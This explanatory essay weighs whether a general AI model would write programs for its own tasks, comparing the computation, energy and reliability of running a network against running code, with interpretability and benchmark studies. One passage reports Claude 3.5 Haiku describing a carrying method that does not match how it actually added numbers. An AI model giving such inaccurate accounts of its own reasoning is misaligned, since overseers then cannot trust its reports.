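# Whether a General Learned AI System Would Write Specialised Tools for Its Own Tasks

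## The question and the terms it needs

A general learned AI system is one whose abilities come from training and cover many kinds of task. Today it is usually a large language model, a neural network that reads and produces text. Such a system can do routine work by running its own network over every piece of text involved, or by writing an ordinary computer program to do the work.

Suppose a company asks a language model to total 10,000 invoices. The model can read them one by one and write out a new subtotal after each. Or it can write about ten lines of code that open each file, find the amount and add it to a total. The code works only if a simple rule can find the amount, such as by looking in a column headed "total due". It can't total photographs of crumpled receipts unless something reads them first.

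Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a very similar case. A manager wants to know which members of a team went over their quarterly travel budget. The team's twenty people have about 2,000 expense lines for flights, hotels and meals. If the model works without a program, all of those lines enter its context (the text it takes as input), and it adds them up person by person. If it writes a short script, the script fetches the lines, totals them for each person, compares each total with that person's limit, and returns only the two or three people who overspent to the model.

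### What a model does at inference

Inference means running a trained network to get an output. The network processes text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large tables of parameters, which are numbers set during training. A step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one and appends it to the text, and the stack runs again to produce the next token.

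This loop runs the same way however hard the next token is to predict. An obvious "the" and the last digit of a long sum each take one pass through the same layers. A standard model can use more computation on a hard step only by producing more tokens, for example by writing out intermediate steps.

The amount of arithmetic in a pass is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass needs about two operations per parameter. *AgentTTS* (2025) gives the count with attention included:

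operations per token ≈ 2M + 4LDt

Here M is the number of parameters (leaving out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers), L the number of layers, D the length of each list and t the number of earlier tokens. The attention term is small for short texts but grows with every token already in the context, so each further token takes somewhat more computation when the context is full of invoices.

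Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small learned router in each layer picks a few sub-networks to run. The model Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them per token, according to *Mixture of Experts*. The rule of two therefore applies to the active parameters, so Kimi K2 performs about 64 billion operations per token, even for a trivial token.

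Reading takes arithmetic, just as writing does. The network can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, which makes reading faster than writing, but each token still goes through the layers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which the average request had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 response tokens.

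The chip also needs time to fetch the parameters from its memory before it can multiply by them. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) considers the simplest case, a model on one chip working with short texts, and takes the time per token to be the larger of pN/B for the fetching and 2Nb/C for the arithmetic. N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, B the rate at which memory delivers bytes, b the number of requests the chip serves together, and C the operations it performs per second. Serving many requests together lets them share one fetch but doesn't reduce the arithmetic each request needs. Both quantities grow in proportion to N.

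A direct program is ordinary code that computes an answer by explicit steps. A compiler translates the code into machine instructions, the elementary operations built into a processor, such as loading a number, adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to another instruction. Adding one invoice to a running total takes a single add instruction and a few more for the loop around it. Opening the file and finding the amount takes far more. Python, which models often use for such scripts, is slower because its interpreter spends many machine instructions on each step. Even so, all of this usually takes several orders of magnitude less computation than a pass through a large network. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025), which counts operations in a system that mixes model calls with ordinary code, treats the code's share as negligible.

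### Tool, harness, code policy and workflow

A **tool** is a program that a model can call. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it more exactly as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its inputs. In the paper's example, a model answering a question about the weather produces "It is" and then the text of a call, check_weather(). Software outside the model detects the call, pauses text generation, runs the weather program and replaces the call with the program's output, "sunny". The model then continues the sentence. The model itself only produces text in an agreed format, and other code has to act on it.

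Wang and colleagues sort tools into those that perceive (a clock), those that act (a function that posts to a website) and those that compute (a calculator). A search engine both computes and perceives. The invoice adder is a computation tool. Under their definition, the program behind the interface can be anything, including another neural network, so a tool need not be a direct program. But a tool has to be a function, which takes an input and returns an output, so arbitrary snippets of code don't count. Ten lines of code with one folder's name written into them can total only the invoices in that folder, but if they are rewritten as a function that accepts any folder, they can total next month's invoices as well. In a post on code execution, Anthropic describes agents that save working code as functions for later use.

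"Tool AI" is a different idea. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the phrase for an AI that advises but does not act. Google Maps, for example, displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. A model that writes a program and runs it on the company's files is acting, so a system can have many tools without being tool AI.

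The code that detects a call and runs the tool is part of the **harness**, the ordinary code around a model that feeds it inputs, checks its outputs and runs its actions. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, follows the word from the straps that tie a horse to a cart, through the scripts with which programmers test software, to the suites that grade models on fixed sets of tasks. A harness in the newest sense does its work while the task is under way. De Macedo sets four conditions for it:

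- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation;
- an interface through which the model can use tools;
- active management of what enters and leaves the model's context;
- at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic check, that does not rely on the model's obedience.

The term "harness" has no settled definition. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. It acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its purpose, to give the model exactly the context it needs at every step. These differences matter little for the present question, because under any of these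 definitions much of the harness is code, and a model that can write code can write parts of its own harness.

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a Google model write code for playing text versions of games such as chess and Sudoku. They distinguish three designs by how much the code takes over. In an action filter, the code lists legal moves and the model ranks them. In an action verifier, the model proposes a move and the code checks whether it is legal; if it isn't, the code prompts the model again with a warning. In the third design, the code picks the move without calling the model during play.

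That last design is a **code policy**, a program that chooses every action in a task, so no model runs during the task. "Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that gives the probability of an agent taking each action in each situation. By de Macedo's conditions, a pure code policy is not a harness, because it contains no model. The idea is older than the current vocabulary. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model turn spoken-style commands into robot programs. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", the model wrote a two-line loop that keeps the robot moving right until an object detector finds an apple. The loop makes the decisions, but the detector can be a trained network, and some of the other programs call the language model again mid-task to interpret a phrase such as "the left most block". Many of these programs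 are therefore code policies only in a loose sense. The ones that Lou and colleagues describe meet the strict definition, since they use only plain Python and standard numerical libraries.

A **workflow** is the whole sequence of model calls, program runs and checks by which a system completes a task. For the invoices, the model might look at three sample files and write the script. The harness would run the script on those three, and the model would compare the result with its own sum. The harness would then run the script on the remaining files, and the model would report the total. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word more narrowly, for systems in which code fixes the order of steps in advance, and calls a system an agent when the model directs the steps as it goes. The wider sense is useful here because it covers both, and a model may begin by directing every step and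 later write code that fixes some of them.

### Four questions

The question of whether a general learned system would write specialised tools for its own tasks contains four separate questions, and evidence on one often does little to answer the others.

*Could the system write such a tool?* Some program must be able to do the task, and the model must be able to write it correctly. A short program can add invoices, but nobody knows of one that can judge whether a letter of apology sounds sincere. For many tasks in between, a program handles most cases and fails on the rest, so the answer depends on whether anything detects the failures.

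*Would the tool save more work than it takes to make?* Writing the program takes tokens, and so does checking it. Checking matters because a script that counts credit notes as positive amounts will get every credit note wrong without raising an error. Somebody also has to provide a closed environment where model-written code can run safely, a burden that Anthropic acknowledges in its post on code execution. If the task is to add three amounts already in the prompt, the model may as well add them directly. A tool's break-even point is the number of uses after which it has saved as much as it took to write and check. This number depends heavily on what the tool replaces. A program that replaces model calls usually reduces the resources needed per use by orders of magnitude, while a faster version of an existing program often saves little, so a large saving from the first kind of tool is not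 evidence about the second.

*Would the system write the tool without anyone telling it to?* A model may be able to write the ten lines, and running them may take far less computation, but the model may still start adding in text. In its developer documentation, Anthropic says that Claude runs code when a request benefits from computation or file handling and answers other requests directly. For borderline requests, it advises users to ask for code explicitly, which would be unnecessary if the model always made the better choice unaided. "Without being told" also needs careful definition, because a model cannot run code unless its harness lets it, and a prompt that mentions the option is already a mild hint, though well short of an instruction.

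A model that writes code can also work on the software that runs it. This software includes the harness, the workflow and the kernels, which are small, heavily used programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying matrices. Improvements to it could in principle help with the next round of work, so the subject touches on self-improvement. Both kinds of saving are possible here, and they are easy to confuse. A workflow that calls the model to sort a list can call a sorting routine instead, which removes the model's computation for that step. A kernel is already a direct program. If a model rewrites it to run twice as fast, the network still has to multiply by every active parameter for every token.

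## How much cheaper a direct program is

Suppose a model with 10^11 (a hundred billion) active parameters has to multiply two 20-digit numbers. At two operations per active parameter, and leaving attention aside, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. If the model sets the sum out as schoolchildren do, it writes 20 rows of up to 21 digits each and then a total of up to 40 digits. That makes 460 digits. With one token per digit and a little layout, the answer takes about 500 tokens, so the operations come to

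500 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^14.

Some models pack three digits into a token, which shortens the text but makes each step harder. Models trained to reason at length may write far more than 500 tokens.

A processor needs a few dozen instructions to compute the same product. Most 20-digit numbers are slightly too long for a 64-bit register, the slot that holds a number while the processor works on it. The program therefore splits each number into two parts, multiplies each part of one by each part of the other, and adds the four results with their carries. At 50 instructions, the ratio is two trillion to one.

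The real reduction in computation is rarely as large as that ratio, because the model has to write tokens to start the program. A call that contains both numbers takes about 50 tokens, 40 for the digits and the rest for code. Writing them takes 10^13 operations, so the program reduces the computation for a single product only tenfold. If the model then reads the 40-digit result and repeats it to the user, it processes another 80 tokens, and the reduction drops to about fourfold.

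Now suppose a file holds many such pairs. A call of the same length can name the file and loop over its lines.

| Products | Operations if the model writes them out | Operations with one 50-token call | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^14 | 10^13 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10^17 | 10^13 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^20 | 10^13 | 10,000,000 |

For n products, using the program reduces computation by a factor of 10^14 n / (10^13 + 50n), which is close to 10n for any realistic n. The program's own computation equals that of the call only when n reaches 200 billion. Starting a Python interpreter adds perhaps tens of millions of instructions, far more than one multiplication takes but less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation in the call.

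The large savings depend on the numbers reaching the program without passing through the model. If the model has to copy each pair of numbers into the call, it writes about 40 tokens per product, and the saving stays near twelvefold however many products there are.

### The same comparison in energy

Counting operations exaggerates the gap between a learned model and a direct program. An AI chip carries out thousands of small multiplications for each instruction it fetches, so each multiplication uses little energy. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy to fetch and schedule each instruction. Comparing the two in joules accounts for this difference.

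Measurements of the energy used to generate one token range from about 0.15 to 30 joules. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 46 models on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that run most large networks. On one B200, the newer chip, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 32B used 0.15 joules per token in conversation and 0.31 in problem solving. Long reasoning takes up chip memory, so the chip could serve only 128 problem-solving requests at once, compared with 512 conversations.

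Older chips use more energy per token. *Position* (2026) collects figures for models of about 65 billion parameters on the H100, the previous generation. These models use roughly 3.5 joules per token in a standard set-up, and a little over 1 joule when engineers compress either the parameters or the stored record of earlier tokens. At the high end, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured 17.5 joules per token at the GPU on mathematics problems and 29.8 for the whole system. Set-ups differ in the model, the number of chips and the number of requests that share them. Chung and colleagues found that the number of requests alone can change the energy per token three- to fivefold.

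One joule per token is a reasonable round figure, and at that rate the written-out product takes 500 joules. If one processor core draws 10 watts and executes ten billion instructions a second, each instruction takes a billionth of a joule, and 50 of them take 5 × 10^-8 joules. The network then uses ten billion times as much energy as the processor. This ratio is 200 times smaller than the ratio in operations, because at one joule per token each of the network's operations uses only five trillionths of a joule, compared with a billionth for a processor instruction. Over the measured range of energy per token, the energy ratio runs from about 1.5 billion to 300 billion.

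For a million products, the model would use 500 million joules, or about 140 kilowatt-hours. One call would use 50 joules for its tokens. If Python spends a microsecond on each line of the file, the loop takes a second and adds 10 joules. The model would therefore use about eight million times as much energy as the call and loop together. This ratio is close to the one from counting operations, because the call uses much more than the loop in both cases.

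For a single product, a program saves less energy than the token count suggests. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy of a request into a fixed part, mostly for reading the prompt and setting up, and a part that grows with every token written. In one test, they ran sixteen requests together on a model with about a billion parameters, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Raising the output from 10 tokens to 512 increased total energy only from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. This implies that the batch used a fixed 1.1 kilojoules or so, plus about 9.4 joules for each token added to all sixteen outputs. By that estimate, 50 tokens of output would take 1.6 kilojoules and 500 tokens 5.8, so cutting the output to a tenth would reduce energy use by less than a factor of four. Larger models and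 shorter prompts will give other numbers, but a model that has read a long prompt has already used part of the energy, whether or not it then uses a program.

These figures go out of date quickly. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt on its Vera Rubin system than on the previous GB300 system when running DeepSeek V4-Pro at 160 tokens a second per user. A thirtyfold cut in energy per token would reduce the ten-billion-to-one ratio to about 300 million to one. Longer reasoning raises the ratio. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports that turning on a model's thinking mode left energy per token almost unchanged but increased tokens per problem by 75% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Each problem then took about 10,500 tokens and 313 kilojoules.

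### Errors over many steps

A processor almost never gets an instruction wrong, while a model has some chance of error at every step it writes. If each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then t steps all succeed with probability p^t, the simple model from which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts. For a calculation of 100,000 steps at 99.99% accuracy per step,

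0.9999^100,000 ≈ e^-10 ≈ 0.000045.

About one run in 22,000 ends without an error. The 20-digit product would be correct 95% of the time if each of its 500 tokens is one step. Over a million products, about 49,000 answers would still be wrong, and nothing in the output would show which ones.

The paper also stresses that, by the same formula, a tiny gain in per-step accuracy makes much longer tasks feasible. If p is the accuracy per step, a model's chance of a flawless run falls to one half after roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps. That is about 6,900 steps at 99.99% accuracy and about 69,000 at 99.999%. To finish 100,000 steps without an error half the time, a model would need to make fewer than seven errors per million steps.

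A real model's error rate varies from step to step. *LEAD* (2026) gave the model the solution strategy in the prompt, so that it only had to carry it out, and found that errors were concentrated in a few hard steps. For a given average accuracy, this doesn't make a flawless run more likely. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 steps succeed 90% of the time and the others never fail. The average is still 99.99%, and the run succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. But the errors are easier to catch, because a check on those 100 steps would find them all. Models may also notice and correct their own mistakes, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out, which the formula doesn't account for. Correction can let a long calculation succeed despite errors, but it takes more tokens.

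A program can also be wrong, but its mistakes tend to come from the code and recur on the same kind of input, so a few well-chosen tests can often find them. A model, by contrast, may get one product right and the next one of the same kind wrong.

### Why a network spends so much on a simple job

The arithmetic above is based on the model running its whole network for every digit. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) offers an explanation for why training doesn't produce a network that does less when the job is simple. He compares two computers running networks of the same design, one trained to predict English words and the other to predict image pixels. At the level of machine instructions, the two do almost the same thing at almost every moment. They copy the same number of bits between the same kinds of memory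 and multiply the contents of the same registers. Only the values in those registers differ, apart from small exceptions such as an instruction that sets negative numbers to zero.

By contrast, two ordinary programs, such as a sort and a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, produce quite different streams of instructions. One may run on four processor cores and the other on a single core. Byrnes attributes the difference to how people build programs and networks. The transform and the sort have separate source code, so the compiler can fit its instructions to each. The two networks share the source code for a generic network, from which the compiler has to produce instructions that will work for any parameters training might later supply.

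Byrnes then imagines swapping the two cases. A transform and a sort could run nearly identical instructions if both were inputs to one simulated general-purpose computer, but they would probably run many orders of magnitude slower. In the other direction, a "superintelligent compiler" could work out what a trained network's trillions of parameters compute. It might recognise that part of the network is a roundabout imitation of random-access memory, and replace it with code that uses the chip's actual memory. Byrnes supposes that the result might run a billion times faster, and more accurately. He uses that number as an illustration rather than an estimate, and doesn't expect such a compiler to exist before AI reaches general human ability.

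Byrnes argues in the essay that people will design the learning algorithm of a future general AI themselves instead of finding it by automated search, because a search would find a version that runs slowly. The argument also applies to tool-writing. A model that writes a multiplication program gives the compiler the source code it lacked for that job. The model can write the program from a description of the task, without deciphering its own parameters. So for any task that people know how to program, writing a tool gets much of the benefit of the imaginary compiler.

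In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about the size of the loss, which he thought was small. He argued that designers can choose a network architecture that fits the most efficient hardware they know how to build, and training can then find ways to use the operations that hardware does well. To make the question exact, he proposed finding the best single, uniform circuit that can do both a Fourier transform and a sort, and comparing it with a circuit built for one of them. With only two algorithms the overhead is at most twofold, because the designer can put both circuits side by side, so a real test needs at least three. Christiano expected that one circuit could run practically every algorithm anyone cares about with an overhead well below tenfold.

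Byrnes answered with two procedures that game-playing systems use. In tree search, a program repeatedly queries a model of the game, keeps track of its position, plays out part of an imaginary game, then returns and updates its estimates. In replay learning, it stores past games in a database and learns from them later. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, can in principle compute anything. But Byrnes thought it would have to carry out these procedures by something like simulating a general-purpose computer, which would be orders of magnitude less efficient. Byrnes also anticipated the objection that nobody would use a plain LSTM for this, and agreed that better architectures will replace it, but replied that people will have designed them, which was the essay's point. Byrnes accepted that the LSTM's handicap could be investigated in more detail, and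 neither side offered a measurement.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Christiano is describing the best architecture that anyone could match to hardware, while Byrnes is describing a particular architecture doing a job it does not suit. The multiplication example fits neither description exactly. Large language models are already well matched to their chips, which is why each operation uses so little energy. They waste energy by performing too many operations, since all 10^11 active parameters take part in writing each digit and most of what they encode has nothing to do with multiplication. Christiano's bound doesn't cover this waste, because it concerns how well a circuit can run a given algorithm. Even if a trained network contains an efficient algorithm for multiplication, the rest of the network still runs.

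### A test on execution paths

Timed comparisons show a much smaller gap when the program's own task is hard. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a software testing task, which was to find an input that would make a program follow a given execution path. An execution path is the series of statements a program executes on one run, including which way it turns at each branch. The 509 paths came from 210 competition-style Python programs and averaged 233 statements and 103 branches.

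The traditional method is symbolic execution. A tool runs the program with symbols in place of actual values, collects the condition at each branch and passes the conditions to a solver, which looks for values that satisfy them all. The study timed CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, on the same 210 programs, and it took an average of 13.0 seconds per program. Thirteen of the 14 models took longer than that on a single path, from 16 seconds for GPT-4.1-nano to 347 for DeepSeek-R1. Only Qwen3-coder was faster, at 12.4 seconds.

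The two jobs differed because CrossHair cannot target a chosen path. It generated inputs that together execute every line of a program, while the models aimed at one exact path. Comparing times also ignores differences in hardware. At the 10 watts per core assumed earlier, CrossHair used 130 joules in 13 seconds. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens of reasoning per path, so at one joule per token it used over fifty times as much. That gap is substantial but far smaller than the ten-billion-fold gap for a multiplication. A solver may have to search through a huge number of combinations, and a core can run over a hundred billion instructions in 13 seconds.

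On very complex paths, the model can be faster than the solver. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini took 361 seconds on its slowest path, and CrossHair hit the researchers' 600-second time limit on the same path. A solver's search can grow explosively with the number of conditions, whereas a model can stop and guess, so it finishes in a bounded time.

A model can finish and still be wrong, however. The best model, o4-mini, found a correct input for 65.6% of the paths, and beyond 50 branches even the strongest models scored below 40% at most lengths. Newer models have overtaken all 14, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do now, but the pattern of mistakes may persist. Wang and colleagues identified the first error in each of 50 failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1. Thirteen were misunderstandings of library functions, seven were misread loops, and only one was a slip in calculation.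 This fits the finding in *LEAD* that errors are concentrated in particular kinds of step.

Some of the models' success also depended on a direct program, a tracer that had labelled each path with the outcome of every branch and the number of every loop iteration. Without those labels, no model solved more than 20% of the paths. Keeping track of such details was evidently hard for these models, though it is easy for a program.

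CrossHair could not run on the study's second set of tasks, 255 functions from real software projects. It requires a declared type for every input, which real Python code often omits, and it treats types it cannot handle as whole numbers or text. o4-mini wrote tests that ran successfully for 53.7% of these functions, and it raised the share of lines tested from 81.1% to 86.5%.

### Where the gap shrinks

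The gap also narrows when the work itself consists of multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers that fill a network's layers. Byrnes gives the example of Hopfield networks, an older design that can recover a stored pattern from a fragment of it. One version updates itself by a rule equivalent to the attention step in current language models. If a task calls for that operation, a language model's architecture already performs it efficiently, and a compiler with full knowledge of the task would have little to improve. Much of image recognition is similar. The best available program for reading a crumpled receipt is itself a trained network, so a general system that switches to it saves computation only to the extent that the new network is smaller.

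It is still far less efficient for a language model to multiply matrices in text than to run a program. Multiplying two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes about two billion operations by the ordinary method, a hundredth of what the example model uses for one token. The answer has a million entries, so writing it out would take at least a million tokens and 2 × 10^17 operations, a hundred million times as many as the program needs, even if the model got every entry right without intermediate steps. The program's advantage disappears only for the matrix multiplications that the network performs internally to produce a token.

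Most practical tasks include some work that a program can't take over from the model, and this limits how much computation the program can save. If one invoice in ten is a photograph that the model has to read, and every invoice would take the model the same amount of computation, the program can cut the total at most tenfold, however little computation it uses itself.

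## Whether a network can run an efficient algorithm inside itself

A model would need external programs less if training had already put good algorithms into its weights. It could then calculate within the pass that produces the next token, without writing out any working. Researchers have found real algorithms for arithmetic inside trained networks, although these are roundabout and take a lot of computation.

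### What networks do with arithmetic

The best-understood example is a tiny network from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but with only one layer. It learned to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 rounds of training it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

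The researchers then worked out its method from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. To add two numbers it adds their angles, using a standard trigonometric identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With a single k, the next-best answer would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed those five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

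A processor can do the same job in about three instructions: add the numbers, compare the sum with 113, and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The dimensions in the paper imply a network of about 227,000 parameters, so computing the answer takes the network more than 400,000 operations.

Large language models use related methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to 28 neurons in a single layer. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside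 a Neural Network* explains that the model places each number on several circles at once. The number 17 sits at 1 on a circle of length 2, at 2 on a circle of length 5 and at 7 on a circle of length 10, and the neurons add on each circle separately.

The 28 neurons that do the addition hold about 344,000 parameters, or 0.004% of the model. Other layers have to turn words into circles and back. The whole model still runs on every pass, which takes about 16 billion operations, whereas a processor adds 6 and 8 with one instruction.

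The adder isn't fully reliable either. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions correctly, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. Most errors came when the answer wrapped around to the start of the cycle. Even on month questions the model got wrong, the researchers recovered the right intermediate sum in 63% of their interventions, so the conversion back to a month was often at fault. The account is probably incomplete, since Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the circular signals tenfold to steer the model's answers.

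In a 2025 study published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" and gets a sum near 92. The other uses a memorised table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match what they saw inside it.

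The model uses the same table entry in quite different text, for example to help predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This reuse makes the mechanism more useful than a memorised list of sums. But a rough estimate plus an exact last digit is enough only for short numbers. It leaves the middle digits of a 20-digit sum undetermined, while a processor adds such numbers exactly with two or three instructions.

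### How many steps fit in one pass

Each layer of a network can do many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of another usually has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a single pass can perform. Researchers have made this limit precise by comparing transformers with threshold circuits, which are built from simple gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

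The main result is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and no written working can compute only what threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute, a class called TC⁰. These circuits may grow wider as the input gets longer, within reasonable bounds, but not deeper. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. If the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this in one pass for graphs of every size.

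The result depends on conjectures because the papers assume, without proof, that fixed-depth threshold circuits cannot solve such problems. It also concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't predict the input size at which an 80-layer model will fail. Nor does it explain every failure at arithmetic. For example, it doesn't explain why a model might fail to multiply two 20-digit numbers in one pass, because fixed-depth threshold circuits can multiply long numbers.

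According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer probably gains power if its number of layers grows even slowly with the length of the input. If the number of layers stayed fixed, their width would have to grow impractically fast to achieve the same.

Written reasoning offers another way around the limit. Each token the model writes goes back into the input, so the next pass can continue from the result of the last. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that writing T steps raises the number of possible dependent steps from the fixed depth to T. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a transformer gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but much more if it grows in proportion to the length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*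 (2026) explains that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on the length of its written reasoning.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist but, as the 2023 paper notes, not that training finds them. Tests on real models fit the theory fairly well. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), written steps improved results only on benchmarks whose problems are inherently serial. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps.

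A model that writes out its working can in principle follow any algorithm, but each step takes at least one full pass through the network.

However, models don't always need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites two 2026 results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Subramani found that the model does well on questions that chain several facts together, and Nanda found that it solves complex reasoning tasks without written reasoning. Neither result contradicts the theory, since a hard problem may require only a modest number of dependent steps.

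### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a well-known paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on long procedures using four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 10 take 1,023. The models had to list every move without tools, and the researchers ran 25 attempts per model at each size.

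Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limits. When the researchers put the solution algorithm into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy hardly changed on this puzzle or on a second one with sliding checkers.

Small errors accumulating over many moves can explain much of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts. If every move is equally likely to go wrong, that implies 99.3% accuracy per move, and all 511 moves for 9 disks would be right only about 3% of the time. But the models' error rate wasn't constant. If it had been, failed 8-disk attempts would have gone wrong near move 90 on average, whereas models typically went wrong around move 40 or 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than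 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. On a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, models failed as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples.

Critics replied that the test measured the wrong thing. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that the study had marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a three-person boat. It also argued that models cut long lists of moves short to save space. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to write out Tower of Hanoi solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks.

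Lawsen then asked instead for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens, more than 65 times as many.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion because the collapse came well within the token limits and the first wrong move came early in the list. This answers the argument about length well, since a model that stops to save space would leave its list unfinished but wouldn't make an illegal move. They had excluded tools because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one out would reveal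 little about reasoning.

The two sets of results are compatible because the models could produce the algorithm but couldn't carry it out reliably for hundreds of steps. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on how "reasoning" is defined. If a system has to complete the task, this unreliability is a reason to run the program outside the network.

Later models still show the same gap on other puzzles. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort, on a task that is unlikely to have a ready-made solution in the training data. A hidden formula combines many small terms, each of which checks whether three particular bits are all 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of bits, each with the formula's output. It must cancel the effect of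 the known terms and identify the next one from 220 possibilities. With 127 known terms, this means checking roughly 2,000 terms across the rows, which is easy but long.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

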